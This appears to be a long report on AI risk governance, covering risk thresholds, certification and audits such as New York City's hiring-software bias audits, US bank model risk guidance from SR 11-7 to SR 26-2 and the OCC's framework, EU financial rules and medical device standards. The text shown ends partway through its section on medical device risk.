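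The bank could also collect little data. If it tests 1,000 decisions and finds no exposure, it might report a probability of zero. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 people among 100,000. Requiring the bank to report this upper figure would give it a reason to test more.

Finally, it could rely on expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm scored at 100,000 contributes 0.1, and so does a 10% chance of a harm scored at 1. But many people would want to treat a possible catastrophe differently from a frequent nuisance.

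Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which assessors consider severity before probability. For example, with some exceptions, the act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, even if harm is unlikely in a given case. Such bans avoid the need to estimate an unknown probability.

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions, but recommends setting limits in advance because the damage could be devastating. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found the evidence on biological weapons too thin for a numerical limit. Numerical limits are therefore easiest to justify for harms that are frequent and countable, such as wrong refusals. For rare catastrophes and serious interference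 with rights, a ban or a strict limit on severity is easier to defend than a precise probability.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

There is some evidence on how well companies judge risks to rights by themselves. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), draws on interviews with people who develop, sell and use such systems. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports 38 interviews in five countries. Many in the field don't know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically, according to EUAA's *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025). This counts against letting companies set the limit, but the sample is small, and better guidance might help as much as a numerical limit.

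Researchers could test this more directly by giving 30 banks the same file on the same model and asking each whether it would launch the model. If nearly all of them set about the same limit, a legal limit would add little. If some accepted a rate three times as high and others refused one only one and a half times as high, applicants' protection would depend on which bank they chose.

A numerical limit also requires a reliable error rate. A bank has no repayment records for people it refuses, so it could approve a small random sample of those its model would refuse and see how many repay. Regulators could then compare banks' forecasts with results over several years. If the forecasts were poor even for common small loans, numerical limits for rarer harms would be hard to justify. Regulators would also need to compare banks before and after a limit took effect, to see whether wrong refusals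 fell or banks only redefined the groups to make their results look better.

These studies would show how much harm each limit does and to whom, but not how many people in group B a bank should be allowed to refuse wrongly. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to let the public help set such limits, for instance through panels. A panel that included people from both groups could compare how limits of 1%, 2% and 3% would affect refusals and interest rates, and choose one. If panels in several countries chose similar limits, lawmakers would have a reasonable basis for a common limit.

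## What certification and audits prove

A limit on wrong refusals protects loan applicants only if somebody can tell whether the bank keeps to it. When the bank announces that its loan model has passed an audit, it could mean any of four things:

- Process: the bank follows a set way of working. It tests the model every quarter, and a manager signs the results.
- Requirements: the model has the properties that a law or standard demands. It logs its decisions, for example, and staff can override it.
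- Test performance: the model does well on a chosen set of cases, such as past borrowers who repaid.
- Harm in use: few real applicants lose out because of the model.

None of these claims implies the next. The bank can hold every meeting on schedule and still approve a bad model. A model with a complete log can still be inaccurate. Good results on past borrowers are weak evidence of how the model will perform on the kinds of people loan officers used to refuse. Even an accurate model can do harm if a branch manager starts using its score to set overdraft fees.

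### Where each kind of evidence fits

| Evidence | Who judges | What it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST self-declaration | The organisation | Process | Outsiders have only the organisation's word |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Process | The organisation sets its own risk criteria |
| EN 18286 audit | The organisation or an outside auditor | Process, for the AI Act's provider duties | Accuracy, data and security need other evidence |
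| AI Act self-assessment | The provider | Requirements | The provider marks its own work unless an authority steps in |
| Notified-body review | An outside body that a member state has designated | Requirements, sometimes test performance | Conditions can change after the review |
| Independent test | An outside tester | Test performance | It covers only the cases and measures the tester chose |

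None of the six directly supports a claim about harm in use. For that, somebody has to follow what happens to people after release.

ISO separates certificates for organisations from marks on products. In ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, ISO (2025) explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be used in a separate product certification scheme to avoid repeating some checks. According to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), EN 18286 is meant to complement other standards on subjects such as accuracy, so a supplier with mediocre software could still pass an audit against it.

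The AI Act lets the bank assess its own loan model, and there are decent reasons for this. The people who built a model know it best, there may not be enough outside assessors for every high-risk system, and an authority can punish a false declaration. But a team assessing its own model tends to repeat its oversights, such as forgetting about seasonal workers.

Among the uses listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems need a notified body, though products such as medical devices need one more often. Under the act, the notified body examines the technical documentation and can demand more evidence. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it has to run its own. It gets access to the model only when other ways of checking have failed. A review of a program that reads scans could therefore rely entirely on the manufacturer's test results, so a buyer should ask who ran the tests.

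### Whether certified firms do better

Supporters of process audits argue that firms will notice problems they used to miss if they have to write down their procedures, name a responsible person and correct their failures. Critics reply that a firm can produce the records and change nothing else. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025), a study of the environmental standard ISO 14001, calls the first outcome substantive adoption and the second symbolic adoption. Both surely happen, and it matters which is more common.

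ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term results, but researchers have studied older management standards. The most encouraging evidence is on workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a standard that requires certain procedures but no particular injury rate. The study combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for individual American workplaces, and compared changes at certified sites with changes at similar uncertified ones. For example, if injuries fell from ten to seven at certified sites and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect of certification would be two fewer injuries.

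They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. They also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Their method allows for lasting differences between workplaces, but it would have more trouble separating the effect of certification from that of other changes made at the same time, such as when a new manager orders a certificate and better machine guards in the same month.

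The effect could well be smaller for AI. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications rarely learns which applicants it wrongly refused and loses little by refusing them, whereas a factory owner knows when a worker gets hurt and usually pays part of the cost.

The results for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, are less encouraging about harm. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Injury rates fell only slightly at companies that adopted the standard, and their total injury costs didn't fall. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies without the standard, and those that survived grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Some of this difference may be selection, since a company that expects to grow has more reason to seek a certificate.

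ISO 9001 concerns the quality customers receive, so perhaps firms mainly improve what a standard requires them to monitor. If so, a bank certified to ISO/IEC 42001 might do little for refused applicants unless it made reducing wrong refusals one of its measured objectives.

The environmental evidence is larger and more mixed. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* followed 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Those that certified more of their sites used less energy per unit of output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy, and relied more on renewables, but the carbon intensity of their non-renewable energy did not improve.

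The paper also lists 16 earlier studies that used measured data instead of managers' opinions. Eight report an improvement, six no significant difference, one a mixed result, and one lower energy efficiency at certified plants. Five of the six studies that found no significant difference covered at most 126 firms or plants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The sixth is harder to dismiss because it covered 7,899 American factories, the largest sample of the 16. One of the eight favourable studies had no uncertified plants for comparison.

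Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues (2020) pooled 53 studies of ISO 14001 and a similar EU scheme, covering 182,926 companies, and found a positive effect on environmental performance. This is a reason to think the average effect is above zero. But pooling doesn't remove a bias the studies share. If cleaner firms seek certificates more often, many of the studies could overstate the benefit. Emissions are also easier to measure than most harm from AI.

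In information security, the field closest to AI, one line of research measures how investors react to certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements that a firm had obtained an ISO 27001 certificate, and found that share prices rose more than expected. Investors evidently value the certificate, perhaps because they correctly see it as a sign of better security, or because they expect it to win customers. Share prices don't show whether certified firms had fewer break-ins.

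The older standards seem to have helped somewhat on average, with large differences between firms. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore a mildly good sign about a supplier, but it doesn't justify skipping a test of the supplier's software.

### New York's audits of hiring software

The most direct evidence on AI audits comes from New York City's hiring law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. Since July 2023, employers in the city that let software largely decide whom to hire or promote have had to get such an audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

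The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

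For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked up 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. An employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score even slightly more weight than the interview, but not if it weights them equally.

Nearly all the ratios the students found were favorable (above 0.8), but an employer with a bad result has a good reason not to publish it, since the figures could help someone suing for discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

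In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024, with less favourable results. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and 83% were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

Missing data can change a result substantially. Suppose the software advances 200 of 400 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants left the question about sex blank. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27.

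Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

The rules allow auditors to use invented test data when real data are too scarce, and some auditors produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator. The rules also allow auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own candidates. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although the demographic data of most applicants were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

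The city's enforcement didn't make up for this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When they phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

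The AI Act may work better than New York's law, because it gives companies less freedom to decide that it doesn't apply to them and has stronger penalties. New York's maximum is $1,500 per violation per day. But missing data would be a problem for any bias test. If the bank tested its loan model for ethnic bias and a third of applicants had left the question about ethnicity blank, it would face the same uncertainty.

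### Independence and competence

New York required auditors to be independent, but many of the audits were still poor, partly because the rules left so much open. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors or standards bodies have to decide how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even an honest auditor can't find a flaw in the supplier's model with access only to the employer's spreadsheet.

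*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have carried out audits under the New York law, proposes a partial remedy. Before calculating any ratios, the auditor checks whether the organisation has proper governance and has assessed the risk of bias. Combining a process audit with a test in this way can catch problems that either would miss alone: the process audit might reveal that nobody knows where the data came from, and the test might reveal a low ratio at a well-run company. The proposal would mean more work for auditors, so its supporters have a financial interest in it.

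ISO/IEC 42006 covers the independence and competence of those who certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Besides the ban on selling consulting to certification clients, ISO's final draft prohibits certifiers from doing a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". An auditor may point out a weakness but may not recommend a specific solution, because the auditor would then be judging their own idea at the next visit. Certifiers also need insurance or similar cover, in proportion to their clients' turnover, for damage caused by failures in the certification.

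The draft requires knowledge of AI methods, the relevant law and the client's industry. The requirement applies to the auditors, the people who select the audit team and those who decide on the certificate. A team can meet it collectively, since one person rarely has all the knowledge. For the bank, the team would need somebody who understands credit scoring.

The standard also has a binding annex on audit time. In the draft, that time depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI. The annex is one of the more useful parts of the standard because certifiers could otherwise compete by offering ever shorter audits.

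But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier an incentive to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund to which all the audited firms contribute. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't require this, and a voluntary standard could hardly do so. It is also too new for anyone to know whether auditors who follow it find more faults.

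### How to measure the harm avoided

No published study appears to show whether organisations that adopt NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or any other general AI framework have fewer incidents or harm fewer people. Crosswalks and gap analyses of the standards compare texts, so they can't show this either.

Comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified organisations would be a poor way to test whether certification reduces harm. A certified hospital has to look for problems and record them, so it might report more incidents than a careless one even if it harmed fewer patients. Better-run hospitals would probably also be the first to seek certification, so a lower count might not be due to certification.

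A fairer study could start with 60 hospitals that use the same appointment software and want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Researchers would randomly assign 30 to begin now and 30 to wait two years. They would use booking records and phone calls to count the patients who turned up but lost their slot to double-booking, and would count patients over eighty separately. Because the researchers would use the same method at every hospital, better record-keeping at the certified ones wouldn't distort the comparison. With only 60 hospitals, the study might miss a small effect.

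If the hospitals refused to have their certification dates assigned at random, researchers could compare newly certified hospitals with applicants still waiting for an auditor. This would remove part of the selection problem, because both groups would have wanted the certificate.

The researchers should also run one standard test of the software at each hospital and keep the auditors' findings. They could then check whether the test or the findings better predict how many patients lose a slot. If the test did, hospitals would have good reason to ask suppliers for test results before asking for a certificate.

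## Banking and insurance

A financial regulator that wants banks and insurers to control AI risks can adopt a general framework such as NIST's or extend the rules the industry already follows. Nobody has yet shown that a general AI framework reduces harm, so the choice depends mostly on what each set of rules was designed to do.

The case for extending existing rules is that banks already have lists of their models, staff who check them, and examiners who can ask to see the results. Harker (2026) makes this argument for the United States in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. A second set of rules might only make a bank document the same model twice. Sector rules can also be more precise, because bank examiners can recognize a bad loan, while a general framework also has to cover other sectors, such as hospitals.

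The case for a general framework is that sector rules reflect the aims of the sector's regulator. Bank supervisors exist largely to keep banks from failing, and a model can harm many customers without endangering the bank. Older rules may also fit new technology badly. A company that sells the same chatbot to a bank, an insurer and a hospital would prefer to answer one set of questions instead of three.

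US banking, with its long-standing guidance on models, is a good test of the first approach.

### Model risk management from 2011 to 2026

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main American text on the subject for 15 years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

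The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and too few people inside the banks questioned the results.

SR 11-7 defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a quantitative estimate. Model risk is the potential for bad consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused output. It can come from errors in the model or from using a sound model for a purpose it wasn't built for.

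Suppose a bank builds a model to predict how many of its small-business loans will default. Under SR 11-7, the bank would list the model in an inventory so that managers know it exists. The developers would write down its purpose, justify their data, and test it with extreme inputs, such as a doubling of interest rates, to find where it stops working.

People independent of the developers would then validate the model before its first use. Validation has three parts: checking whether the design makes sense, comparing predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis), and monitoring the model afterwards. If the model predicted that 2% of the loans would default and 5% did, the validators would have to find out why.

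The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. For example, a junior analyst whose bonus depends on the launch date may be competent but lacks the incentive to criticize the model and the influence to get it changed.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also noted that people who use models are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may believe that model risk is low simply because the results look good for the bank. This is a serious problem in lending, where a creditworthy applicant whom the model refuses never appears among the bank's losses.

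SR 11-7 went further than the general frameworks because examiners could check whether the people who reviewed a model were separate from those who built it. NIST recommends this separation but has no way to find out whether organizations follow it. According to American Banker, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies had called it guidance.

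### The replacement of 17 April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. A consultancy's comparison, Management Solutions' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), finds that the basic structure of development, validation and governance survives. The changes are mostly in scope and force:

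| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Model | A quantitative method based on theory | A complex one; simple arithmetic and purely rule-based software don't count |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused output | Adverse financial consequences associated with models |
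| Validation | Independent of development, and before first use | Depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart; may follow first use in urgent cases |
| Internal audit | Part of the framework | Has a role if the bank gives it one |
| Force | Supervisors expected banks to follow it | No supervisory criticism for departing from it |

The last change probably matters most, because banks normally expect to explain any departure from supervisory guidance. Here the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the text. A footnote still lets supervisors act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. But an examiner who finds an unvalidated model can no longer rely on the guidance alone and has to show that it is unsafe or unlawful.

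The new approach to validation is easier to defend because an independent team that approves everything is useless, and a small bank may not have enough specialists for two teams. The drawback is that an outsider can check reporting lines much more easily than how carefully someone reviewed a model.

The word "financial" narrows SR 26-2's definition of model risk. Suppose a fraud model wrongly freezes 500 customers' accounts on payday, and some of them miss their rent. The bank may lose only a few hours to phone calls. SR 26-2 doesn't specify whose finances count, but its examples all concern the bank: financial loss, errors in financial reporting, and flawed financial and risk management decisions. The older definition could have covered the missed rent, although its examples also concerned the bank.

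The OCC withdrew several other texts at the same time, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and compliance issues (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The laws against discrimination in lending still apply.

### The gap for generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a large bank's machine-learning model for loan decisions. The bank is supposed to choose suitable controls for a chatbot or an agent through its general risk management.

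The agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a public request for information on banks' use of AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described the request as planned.

The industry's complaint, which the column in American Banker puts well, is that the agencies removed a framework that didn't fit language models and put nothing in its place. The column accepts that the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, suited fixed statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. But examiners will still want to know how a bank tests and monitors its agents, and the bank has to guess what answer would satisfy them. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and a validator, but when several agents pass work to one another, it is much harder to say who was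 at fault for a bad decision.

The American Bankers Association, however, welcomed the guidance because it makes room for responsible innovation, according to the same column. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reminds banks that they still have to manage the risks.

Critics outside the industry object more strongly. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion, arguing that it leaves banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems on their own. State attorneys general have also asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

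A temporary exclusion is reasonable if the old tests don't work on the new systems. But the agencies defined the exclusion by technology, which has an odd result. An agent that can send customers' money to other accounts is excluded, even though a model that forecasts how much cash a large bank's branches need is covered.

Supervisors began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June, examiners had begun to raise it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group of state bank supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), and most of those banks are presumably well below the $30 billion mark. By October,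 banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six unnamed people quoted in Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* (Bulletin 2026-54), which uses the new federal term "SI" for AI. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance covers the rest. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the text with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

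The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human control and cybersecurity, appear in two pillars each.

| Pillar | What an examiner looks at | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
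| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance; human control; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much authority to act it has given the system, and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This approach is an improvement because SR 26-2 would cover neither system.

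Suppose a bank has an AI assistant that drafts replies to complaints, and a clerk approves each one. The OCC calls this human-in-the-loop control. If the bank then lets the assistant pay refunds of up to $200 without approval, while a supervisor watches and can stop it, this becomes human-on-the-loop control. The assistant now has more power and less supervision, so the bank might limit its daily total, test it more often, and practise switching it off. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors that could raise the risk class, including the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the action. For example, a refund is fairly easy to correct, but a closed account may not be.

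The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks don't have to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they are willing to take) for it. The reasoning is that AI changes risks banks already manage. A bad lending model creates credit risk, and a chatbot that gives false information about fees creates compliance risk. If a bank moved the job of managing these risks to an AI department, the lending managers might stop feeling responsible for their own model.

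But AI can also spread one fault across several categories. If a bank uses the same language model to summarise loan files, screen payments and answer customers, a bad update could affect all three at once, and each department might notice only its own part. SR 26-2 treats it as sound practice to add up the risks of connected models. The OCC says in the examiner framework that it isn't implying any requirement to do the same for AI. That seems a mistake when so many banks depend on a few suppliers.

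The text may also be inconsistent on this point. Phillip Basil of Better Markets says so in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), and argues that it matters because the category shapes the limits and controls that banks set. Morrison Foerster reports that under the governance component, a bank's board "may establish an SI risk appetite". Strictly speaking, this wording permits a risk appetite without requiring one, but an examiner could still read it as a hint that the board should set one.

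The framework has even less formal force than the April guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) says it sets no expectations for banks, which aren't expected to use it to assess themselves. It often uses "may" and "could" where the 2011 guidance used "should". A bank preparing for an examination would still be unwise to ignore the framework, because it shows what the examiner may ask.

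### The EU: a general law with an allowance for banks

The EU chose the general approach, with concessions to the sector. The AI Act's high-risk class includes credit scoring, with an exemption for fraud detection, and software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include motor or home insurance.

If a bank or insurer meets the internal governance rules in EU financial law, Article 17 of the AI Act treats it as having met most of its duty to run a quality management system, so it doesn't have to build a second management system. The same applies to its duty under Article 26 to monitor the AI systems it deploys. The national financial authorities that already supervise these firms will normally enforce the act for them.

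This allowance does not cover three parts of the quality system: the risk management process under Article 9, monitoring after release, and the reporting of serious incidents. The division is sensible because a bank's existing committees and records can show who is responsible for a model, but they were not set up to find out whether it violates applicants' rights.

In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA) published a mapping of the EU AI Act against EU banking and payments law, with a focus on credit scoring. The EBA found no significant contradictions, but expected banks to need some effort to combine the two sets of requirements. A bank that complies with banking law does not necessarily comply with the act.

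*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that EU banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026.

The August 2025 opinion of EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, covers AI systems in insurance that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as software that prices motor cover or handles claims. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems, including the rule that insurers must act in customers' best interests, and creates no new duties. The opinion addresses fairness, data, records, explanation, human oversight and security, in proportion to the risk. Insurance law therefore gives some protection to a driver whose premium doubles because of a faulty postcode variable,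 but that protection depends on how actively the national supervisor applies the law.

### Other versions

Four other texts lie at different points between the two approaches:

| Text | Status when issued | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| US Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, backed by the Treasury | Voluntary; February 2026 | Adapts NIST's framework into 230 control objectives |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Final in September 2025; due to apply from 1 May 2027 | Extends model risk management to AI at banks and insurers |
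| UK: Supervisory Statement 1/23 | In force since May 2024 | Sets five model risk principles for banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital |
| Singapore: guidelines on AI risk management | Proposal for consultation; November 2025 | Sets AI-specific expectations for all financial institutions |

Financial rules on AI changed quickly during 2026, so a firm should look for later versions, especially of the Singaporean text.

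The Treasury-backed framework is the closest equivalent to a financial-sector version of NIST's framework. It is much more detailed than NIST's, which has only 72 subcategories. A firm first assesses how far it has adopted AI, which determines how many of the objectives apply. A credit union with one chatbot can therefore leave out most of them.

Canada's supervisor widened model risk management to include AI a few months before the US agencies narrowed theirs. A bank that operates in Toronto and New York could therefore have to put a model through formal risk management for the Canadian supervisor, while the US agencies have no specific guidance for it. CRA also finds that countries' approaches to model and AI risk increasingly diverge.

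Under Singapore's proposal, which covers generative AI and agents, firms should keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The proposal is similar in substance to the OCC's framework, but it is addressed to the firms themselves.

### Customers

Compared with the general frameworks, the sector rules add examiners with the authority to demand the validation report and talk to the validators. The rules also deal better with purchased software. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand and monitor a supplier's model, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

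They are much weaker on harm to customers. SR 26-2 mentions clients once, in a list of changes that can make a model less accurate. It does not cover asking borrowers what could go wrong or compensating them when something does, both of which the OECD expects.

Supporters of the sector approach can reply that good model management helps customers anyway. FinRegLab (2026), a research group that has proposed its own framework for machine-learning credit models, says more accurate models can reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay them. That is true, but a bank that counts only its own losses may still not pay for better data on a small group of applicants. It also has little reason to explain a refusal to someone it doesn't want as a customer.

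They can also argue that model guidance was never meant to do this job. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Better Markets agrees, and wants regulators to reject the excuse that a model is too complex to explain. It also wants Congress to write disparate-impact analysis into law. This analysis compares results between groups regardless of intent, and is often the only way to catch a model that uses neutral-looking data, such as shopping patterns, as a proxy for ethnicity.

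The organisation's main objection to the OCC's framework is that it fails to address unexplained refusals and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. It also says the OCC omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, as NJTODAY.NEWS reports. The first criticism is largely fair, although the framework's components do mention effects on customers, payments or other remedies for them, and the difficulty of explaining an opaque system's decisions, according to Morrison Foerster. The second depends on how much weight one gives the word "may", because the framework suggests that boards may name accountable executives, which is much weaker than saying that the board is responsible for the result.

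Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. An explanation would help applicants correct errors, such as a wrong income figure. Audits would be more useful for finding unfairness between groups, because an applicant can't tell from a single refusal how the model treats everyone else.

The UK covers the treatment of customers in a separate rule, the Consumer Duty. Since July 2023, it has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whatever technology they use, including AI agents. The rule therefore doesn't need to define AI. However, it doesn't explain how to test a model, so firms still need model guidance or a general framework for that.

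This evidence supports extending sector rules for inventories, validation and examination, because banks and supervisors already know how to do these things. Harm to customers needs a separate rule and an authority to enforce it. The AI Act comes closest to this combination for loans and for life and health insurance, though its duties for them don't start until December 2027.

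## Medical devices and medicines

The rules for medical devices also predate the AI frameworks, but unlike the US guidance on bank models, they have always addressed harm to the people the product is for. In its guidance on machine learning in devices, ISO (2026) therefore defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and reserves ISO 31000's definition for the management of organisations.

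### Three older standards

ISO 14971 applies the usual risk management cycle to a device's whole life, including after it goes on sale. According to *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices*, the standard doesn't define acceptable levels of risk, so manufacturers set their own criteria, as they would under NIST's framework.

The manufacturer must also show that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the overall residual risk. A heart pump that causes strokes in a few patients may be acceptable if most patients would die without it. The same risk would be unacceptable in a fitness band because its benefits are much smaller.

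ISO 13485 sets requirements for the manufacturer's quality management system, including procedures for design, suppliers, production and complaints. The FDA has based its quality regulation on it since February 2026. IEC 62304 covers the software lifecycle from planning to maintenance, and requires more work on software that could seriously injure someone. It also requires compliance with ISO 14971, as *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* explains.

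Most of this works for AI without changes, but there are two gaps. IEC 62304 was written when software behaved differently only after a programmer had changed it, but retraining can change a model's outputs while the code stays the same. Manufacturers also identify hazards partly from experience with similar devices, and BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) warns that this experience may be lacking for AI.

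### One hazard from cause to control

BSI's text is the British edition of AAMI TIR34971, a guide from the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. The guide tells manufacturers what to look for at each step of ISO 14971, such as incomplete data, bias, security problems and users who trust the software too much, and adds no steps of its own. One of its examples is a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background of the wolf photos.

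Suppose a program checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest. If most of the patients with collapsed lungs in the training images already have a tube, the model could learn to recognise the tube rather than the collapsed lung.

| Step | In this example |
|---|---|
| Cause | The training data contain few untreated patients |
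| Hazard | The model gives low scores to collapsed lungs without a tube |
| Hazardous situation | An untreated patient's image waits at the bottom of the queue at night |
| Harm | The patient's breathing fails before anyone reads the image |

*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* divides the probability of harm into the probability that the model makes an error and the probability that the error then leads to harm. Suppose a model misses 100 of every 1,000 untreated collapsed lungs, and the delay seriously harms 2% of the patients it misses. The model's errors then seriously harm 2 of every 1,000 patients with an untreated collapsed lung. If the manufacturer's limit is 1 in 1,000, it has to reduce the risk.

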